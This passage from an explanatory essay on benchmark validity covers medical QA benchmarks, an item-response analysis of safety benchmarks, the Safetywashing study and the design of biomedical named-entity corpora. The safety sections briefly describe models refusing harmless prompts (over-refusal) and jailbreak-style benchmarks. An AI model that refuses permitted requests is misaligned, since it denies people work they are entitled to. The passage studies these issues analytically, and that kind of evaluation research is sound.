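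The fall in accuracy has several possible causes. Unlike the hospital notes, MedQA lists possible answers. When Alaa and colleagues added more options to the MedQA questions, every model's score dropped, so some of the difference comes from the format. They also compared the content, using a program to extract medical concepts from both kinds of text and sorting the decisions into 15 clinical situations, such as diagnosis and the safety of a treatment. MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis compared with treatment. Its descriptions also contain far fewer concepts than real notes because exam writers leave out whatever the candidate does not need, so the exam hardly tests a doctor's ability to decide what to ignore.

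The hospital records are an imperfect standard too. Two patients whose notes mention the same drug may have little else in common, and Alaa and colleagues say a shared answer may not be the best measure of similarity between cases. The answer key is also the doctor's decision, and another doctor might reasonably have chosen a different drug.

Some researchers propose replacing fixed medical benchmarks with studies of whether a model improves doctors' decisions, or with simulated patient conversations. Alaa and colleagues reply that studying doctors' decisions requires installing the model in a hospital, which most researchers cannot do, and that a simulation is also a constructed test that needs validation. They suggest instead that hospitals run public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the resulting validity figures, so that patient data stays in the hospital. A hospital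 could then choose a benchmark that had predicted performance on patients like its own.

### What single prompts show about safety scores

No safety benchmark has an equivalent of METR's maintainers in the studies considered here. The available evidence concerns what else, besides safety, raises or lowers the scores. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from a non-profit AI institute in the United States, looks for this in the individual prompts. It uses a form of item response theory in which each model has several abilities instead of one. With two abilities, the usual formula is

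probability of success = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*a*<sub>1</sub>*θ*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*θ*<sub>2</sub> − *d*)</sup>),

where *θ*<sub>1</sub> and *θ*<sub>2</sub> are the model's abilities, *d* reflects the difficulty of the prompt, and *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> measure how strongly the prompt depends on each ability. Suppose a prompt has *a*<sub>1</sub> = 0.2 and *a*<sub>2</sub> = 1.5, and a model has a 50% chance on it. One more unit of the first ability raises the chance to 55%, and one more unit of the second raises it to 82%. Whatever its makers call the prompt, it mainly tests the second.

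Ai2 fitted the method to the results of 100 open models on more than 34,000 prompts from 16 benchmarks, six for reasoning and ten for safety. The fit did not use these two labels. It produced two main abilities, which Ai2 named "general reasoning" and "safety" after the benchmarks that depended on them. The table shows how benchmark scores correlate with each ability. The direction of an ability in such a model is arbitrary, and in Ai2's own table higher values of the safety ability mean worse safety, so the signs for safety are reversed here.

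| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| WildJailbreak | refusing disguised harmful requests | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

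BBQ scores track reasoning ability almost entirely. One BBQ question, about a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber, is meant to reveal prejudice about age, but the model also has to keep track of who is who and rely on the evidence in the text. A model that fails to do this will get such questions wrong whether or not it is prejudiced. Desai and colleagues, using different models and a simpler method, also found that BBQ's accuracy score has more in common with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias.

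WMDP contains questions about biology, chemistry and computer security whose answers could help someone cause harm, so a model counts as safer when it answers fewer of them correctly. A high safety score may mean that a developer has removed dangerous knowledge or trained the model to withhold it, but a weak model that never learned these subjects would score just as well.

Some benchmarks also mix different kinds of prompts. In WildJailbreak, 250 of the 2,250 prompts are harmless and check whether a model refuses too readily. Results on these depend more on reasoning, while results on the harmful prompts depend on safety. In HarmBench, requests for copyrighted text, such as the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song, have much less to do with the safety ability than requests for phishing emails do. Changing the proportions of these prompts would change what the total score measures, just as changing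 the balance of hereditary and drug-induced diseases would in a medical corpus.

The name "safety" may be too broad. The benchmarks that define this ability mostly test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so "refusal" would be more exact. BBQ's correlation of 0.06 with this ability shows that it does not measure refusal, which nobody expected it to do. Its correlation of 0.85 with reasoning is more damaging. Ai2 acknowledges that a different set of benchmarks could produce different abilities, and all the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

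Ai2 also tested the method on answers it had not seen. The method predicted 79% of them correctly, compared with 70% for a simple rule based on each model's average score on the benchmark. These answers come from the same benchmarks, so the result supports the description of the prompts but doesn't show that a model with a safe score behaves safely in use.

### When safety scores rise with capability

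Two years before BenchMIRT, *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything that would not improve anyway as models become more capable. The researchers gave each model a "capabilities score", based on the first principal component of the models' results on a set of general benchmarks. They then computed the Spearman correlation between this score and the score on each safety benchmark.

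Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability or the amount of computation used in training. Correlations were high for tests of alignment, truthfulness and resistance to fixed sets of adversarial inputs. They were lower for tests of bias, *calibration* (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model. More capable models did worse on tests of flattery and of knowledge useful for weapons.

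The result for weapons knowledge matches BenchMIRT's for WMDP. The results for bias seem to differ, since BenchMIRT links BBQ closely to reasoning. But the bias label covers several benchmarks, and BBQ can be scored in more than one way. Scoring by correct answers rewards reading skill, while the share of a model's errors that follow a stereotype depends less on how many errors it makes.

*Safetywashing* is named for the risk that developers will present general progress as progress on safety. A larger model may score higher on truthfulness simply because it knows more facts, even if the company that trained it did no safety work.

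One reply is that the larger model is still more truthful, and people who rely on its answers benefit from fewer false statements whatever caused the improvement. Behaving safely can also require understanding. A model has to recognize the difference between a request for a weapon and a question about chemistry homework to refuse only the first, which may be why performance on the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak depends on reasoning. In that case, a valid test would correlate highly with capability. Ai2 likewise writes that its findings do not necessarily mean the benchmarks are flawed.

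A truthfulness score can support the claim that a model makes fewer false statements than its predecessor, but it can't show that a training method designed for safety worked unless the researchers compare models of equal capability. A higher score doesn't show that the model is safer overall, because the increase in capability that can raise the score also makes the model more knowledgeable about weapons.

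Researchers could test whether a safety benchmark adds anything to a capability score by borrowing a method from Thellmann and colleagues, who asked whether translated exams predict native ones after accounting for model size and reading ability. For safety, researchers might predict how often a model gives harmful help in actual use, first from the capability score alone and then with the benchmark added. The capability score goes in first because capability alone can make the benchmark correlate with safe behaviour. Suppose capability correlates 0.8 with the benchmark and 0.6 with safe behaviour in use. The benchmark would then correlate 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with safe behaviour even if it contained no other information about it. Only a correlation above 0.48 would be evidence that the benchmark improves on the capability score's prediction.

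## How should a benchmark's corpus be designed and reported?

A benchmark's builders largely determine what its score can mean before anyone runs a system on it. They decide what counts as a right answer, where the texts come from and which documents go into the test set, and users can undo few of these decisions. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and made eight recommendations to builders. Three concern defining the ability, three choosing the items and two analysing the results.

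### Defining the ability

Bean and colleagues want builders to define precisely the ability they intend to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, and justify the claim that the items measure that ability. The definition should also state what it excludes. Even where experts disagree about a term such as reasoning, a builder can say that repeating a memorized answer does not count.

In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the ability being tested has several parts, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each one separately. In a disease benchmark, the parts are finding a disease name, marking where it starts and ends, and choosing its identifier. With separate scores, a user could see that a program finds nearly every name but often picks the wrong identifier.

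Answer formats can distort a score too. About a fifth of the benchmarks require structured output such as JSON, a data format in which one misplaced bracket can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Bean and colleagues advise builders to test formatting separately and to allow retries. For GSM8K, they suggest that models submit an arithmetic expression for the scoring program to calculate. Scores would then no longer depend on whether the evaluator had supplied a calculator.

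### Choosing and splitting the texts

The recommendations on items are to sample representatively, report the limits of reused data and prepare for test questions leaking into training text. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks draw any items at random from a defined set. Builders more often pick items to suit a purpose (55.2%) or filter a larger set by fixed rules (46.2%), and some combine methods. These figures are rough because Bean and colleagues' reviewers often disagreed about which method a paper used.

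Random sampling includes each kind of item in proportion to how often it occurs, but it leaves very few items of rare kinds. To estimate an accuracy of 80% to within five percentage points, a builder needs about 1.96<sup>2</sup> × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05<sup>2</sup> = 246 independent names. If drug-induced disorders made up 0.05% of disease names, as in NCBI-Disease, annotators would have to label about 490,000 names in random texts to find 246 drug-induced disorders. If the share were 5.8%, as in BC5CDR, they would have to label about 4,200.

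*Stratified sampling* avoids this by fixing the number of items for each stratum in advance. Leaman and colleagues propose a similar way to extend a corpus: look for gaps by period, journal, topic and vocabulary branch, then choose documents that fill them. When builders combine corpora, they should also check that the new one adds concepts instead of repeating familiar names. A builder could find abstracts on drug-induced disorders through their index terms, but would miss diseases too new to have a term. Adding such abstracts also makes rare diseases look common, so the builder should publish each stratum's share of the source to let users restore the original proportions.

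Leaman and colleagues warn that simpler labelling can raise agreement between annotators while removing ambiguity that occurs in real text. Dropping the cases on which annotators disagree may have the same effect. GSM8K, for example, includes only problems for which two people reached the same answer, which makes the answer key more reliable but may exclude some problems that are hard to interpret.

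Leaman and colleagues recommend that builders measure how many names and concept identifiers the training and test portions share before releasing a split. Repeats can be worth keeping even when overlap is high, because users' documents also contain familiar names, and a test without any would underestimate how well a program does on those documents. It is more useful to mark each test mention as a seen name, a new name for a seen concept, or a new concept, as Kim and Kang did, and to publish a score for each category.

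Builders of language-model benchmarks cannot measure overlap this way, because they rarely know what a model was trained on. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private. For GSM8K, they would also add a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to keep a benchmark out of their training data. Neither step removes reworded copies of the public questions, and a canary string works only if developers filter for it.

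### What to publish with the scores

Leaman and colleagues want anyone reporting on a biomedical corpus to include their five families of statistics, from annotation density to terminology coverage, and to state whether the labels have identifiers. They have released free software to compute these statistics. Such a report would have immediately shown a team building a COVID-19 search engine that most of NCBI-Disease dates from before 2000.

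Bean and colleagues also recommend that builders report the sample size and a margin of error for each main score and study the errors that models make. If most errors on a reasoning test come from misread instructions, the score partly measures something other than reasoning, and the builder may need to change the test.

Few builders publish the result for every item. This would be the most useful addition, because users could then group the items in ways the builder never considered.

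### Reweighting a score to fit another use

A user who has a score for each stratum can recompute the weighted average with the shares found in the documents that matter. In the invented example, model A is right on 90% of hereditary diseases and 60% of drug-induced ones, while model B is right on 75% and 80%. For a hospital whose records contain equal numbers of both, the scores are

model A: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75

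model B: 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 80 = 77.5.

The hospital would choose model B without rerunning either model, although model A leads by eight points on the corpus that is 80% hereditary diseases.

The hospital does have to find out its own mix. If its staff label 200 names and half are hereditary diseases, the true share is probably between 43% and 57%. This range only just excludes the share at which the two models tie, about 57%, and it would be wider if many of the names came from the same records.

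Reweighting also increases the uncertainty of a score. A rough effective sample size, which treats all strata as equally variable, is

1 / (*w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>/*n*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>/*n*<sub>2</sub> + …),

where each *w* is the new share of a stratum and each *n* is the number of test items in it. If the benchmark has 800 hereditary and 200 drug-induced names, an equal mix makes the 1,000 names worth 640. The gap of 2.5 points between the models then has a standard error of about 2.4 points if their errors are unrelated, so model B's lead could easily be chance.

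Reweighting fails when a stratum has almost no items, and it is impossible when a stratum has none, because there is no accuracy to weight. NCBI-Disease has about three drug-induced names among its 6,892 labels. If a user gave those three half of the weight, the score would be only about as precise as one from 12 evenly weighted names. If drug-induced names made up 5.8% of the labels, as in BC5CDR, the same weighting would still give only the precision of about 1,500 evenly weighted names.

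Reweighting cannot fix labelling rules either. NCBI-Disease does not label "pain" as a disease, so a program that marks the word is scored as wrong whatever the weights. A user who needs "pain" labelled has to relabel the texts. Boundary rules affect every stratum in the same way, though a user can reduce their effect by giving credit for overlapping answers.

Precision is harder to reweight than recall. Users can reweight recall by disease branch, but a false alarm is not a disease, so it belongs to no branch. To reweight precision, users need strata that cover whole documents, such as journal or topic.

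### Three accounts of a valid score

Validity theorists disagree about what would justify calling a benchmark score a measure of disease recognition, even when the corpus is well sampled. Researchers would run different studies depending on which theorist's account they followed.

Freiesleben, following Cronbach and Meehl, would have a builder start from a network of predicted relations between abilities. The work has four steps:

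1. State which narrow tasks make up the ability and how it relates to other abilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each task.
3. Check whether the scores correlate as predicted.
4. Where they do not, revise the benchmarks or the theory.

For reasoning, Freiesleben takes the network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, in which narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence make up broad abilities. Recognizing disease names is closer to a narrow task, so the main requirement would be that independently built tests of it agree strongly. A benchmark builder might also predict that scores on these tests correlate less strongly with scores on tests of recognizing chemicals.

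The existing corpora do not clearly meet that requirement. Kühnel and Fluck tested five programs trained on NCBI-Disease, and seven of the ten pairs of programs ranked in the same order on both disease corpora. That is a Kendall's tau of only 0.4, although five programs are too few for a firm conclusion.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, begin with the claim that somebody wants to make and work back to the evidence it needs. Like Messick and Kane, they hold that validity depends on how people interpret and use a score. But they do not follow Messick in treating every kind of validity as part of construct validity. Their position is closest to that of the educational researchers Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who want the evidence to suit the purpose of the test. For a disease benchmark, three claims would need different evidence:

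- *The program will do about as well on new abstracts of the same kind.* The benchmark measures this directly. Its builder must show that the items cover the relevant diseases and that the result holds wherever the user wants to apply it.
- *The program will find disease names in COVID-19 preprints.* This is a different outcome, so somebody must also show that benchmark scores predict it.
- *The program understands medical language.* This is an abstract ability. The claim needs all the evidence above, along with proof that the score rises with other measures of understanding and not with mere memory for names.

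Salaudeen and colleagues stress that a benchmark too weak for a broad claim may still support a narrow one. They too think that researchers need a network like Cronbach and Meehl's to measure abstract abilities, which they say AI research mostly lacks.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) give the most demanding account of validity in *The Concept of Validity*, requiring that the attribute cause the differences in scores. A benchmark builder who accepted this would have to change a program's ability to recognize diseases and check whether the score changes too. The builder would also have to change other things, such as where the program tends to start and end the disease names it marks, and check whether the score stays the same.

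Kim and Kang's experiments come close to such a test. Their word list did about as well on BC5CDR's diseases as BioBERT did after training on the other corpus, so two programs can get similar scores for quite different reasons. When they shortened a single name in the training data, "EA-2", BioBERT lost most of its recall on COVID-19, so that recall did not come from a general ability to recognize new diseases.

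The accounts conflict when a score predicts an outcome well but nobody knows why. Salaudeen and colleagues would accept the score for that prediction, but Borsboom and colleagues would not call it a valid measure of the attribute. For a developer choosing a program for a known kind of text, evidence that a score predicts the outcome is the most relevant and usually the easiest to collect. Knowing why it does so matters more when the texts are likely to change, because a prediction that depends on a chance feature of the training data can fail without warning.

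### Do the corpus statistics predict anything?

Leaman and colleagues argue that their statistics can warn of poor transfer between corpora, but they did not run any systems to check. Other results partly support their claim. Kim and Kang found much lower recall on unfamiliar names, which suggests that train-test overlap affects scores. But the subjects in MMLU-Pro rank models so similarly that each subject's share of the questions should hardly affect the order. A statistic can therefore describe a real difference between two corpora without predicting which system will do better.

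Comparing published corpora would not settle the question. Only two of the nine label diseases in general abstracts and link them to identifiers, and they differ in many ways at once, including their guidelines. A better experiment would build its own test sets from one large collection:

1. Take a corpus labelled under a single set of rules, such as MedMentions, and set part of it aside for training.
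2. From the rest, assemble test sets that differ in domain mix, terminology coverage, annotation density and lexical variation. With a high and a low level of each, there are 16 combinations. All the sets should have the same share of names seen in training.
3. Before running any system, record how much each statistic should change the scores and the ranking.
4. Train ten or more programs of different kinds on the same documents and run them on every test set.
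5. Compare the predictions with the results, and with predictions based only on the size of the corpus and the type of name.

The researchers would also need several test sets for each combination, to see how much scores vary by chance. Some combinations may be hard to build, because changing the subject of the documents usually changes the diseases in them. The researchers would then have to repeat the experiment on a second corpus, since relations found in MedMentions might not hold elsewhere.

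If the statistics predicted scores but not rankings, they would help users judge how many errors to expect but not which program to buy. If they predicted neither, they would still describe what a corpus contains, but builders would have less reason to spend money balancing a corpus on them.

### Costs and objections

Balanced corpora are expensive to label. A test with 20 disease branches and 246 names in each needs 4,920 labelled names, about five times as many as the NCBI-Disease test set has. It needs even more if names from the same document lead to the same errors. A builder with less money could use fewer, broader strata or accept wider margins of error. With a margin of ten points instead of five, about 62 names per branch would be enough.

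Many small strata also produce false findings. If two programs are equally good on all 20 branches and a user tests each branch separately at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will look significant. Builders can limit this by naming the important strata before they see any results.

Detailed reporting lets users check a claim against their own documents. A user who reads that a program "finds hereditary diseases and tumours in abstracts from before 2000" can compare that description with the documents at hand, but cannot tell from "recognizes diseases" where the program will fail. Some builders may object that the narrower claim is unimpressive, and it does attract less interest.

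People disagree about whether a paper has met a checklist, as Bean and colleagues' reviewers often did. A program that counts labels or overlapping names avoids this problem. Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, but they ask builders to publish the completed checklist with a reason for each item they skip. Salaudeen and colleagues are more sceptical of checklists, because new evidence can overturn a claim that once seemed well supported.

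### Official guidance

Governments have begun to ask for some of this information. *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks define the ability being tested and what it excludes, measure its parts separately, and consider how well the items cover the relevant tasks. Several points repeat Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word. The Network also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that the results hold under real conditions. *Best Practice* does not specify statistics for measuring coverage, and building new benchmarks is outside its scope.

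The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary draft on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, announced in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026). A later NIST draft proposes templates for documenting datasets and models, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026).

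NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which covers only the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which covers the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the benchmark's questions are only one sample from that population. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. The wider margin does not account for kinds of question that the builder never sampled, so users still need to know what the corpus leaves out.

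NIST analysed 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found that chemistry was harder for the models than physics or biology. Models would therefore score lower on a version with more chemistry. The question writers' difficulty ratings had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models, so balancing a test by such ratings may not balance it for models.

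Evaluators often adjust their prompts to get the best performance from a model. The Network recommends using 70–80% of the items for these adjustments and only 20–30% for the reported score, which makes small strata an even greater problem. A stratum of 40 questions would keep only 8 to 12 for the reported score, and a builder who wants 246 would need 820 to 1,230 items per stratum. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that absolute numbers matter more.
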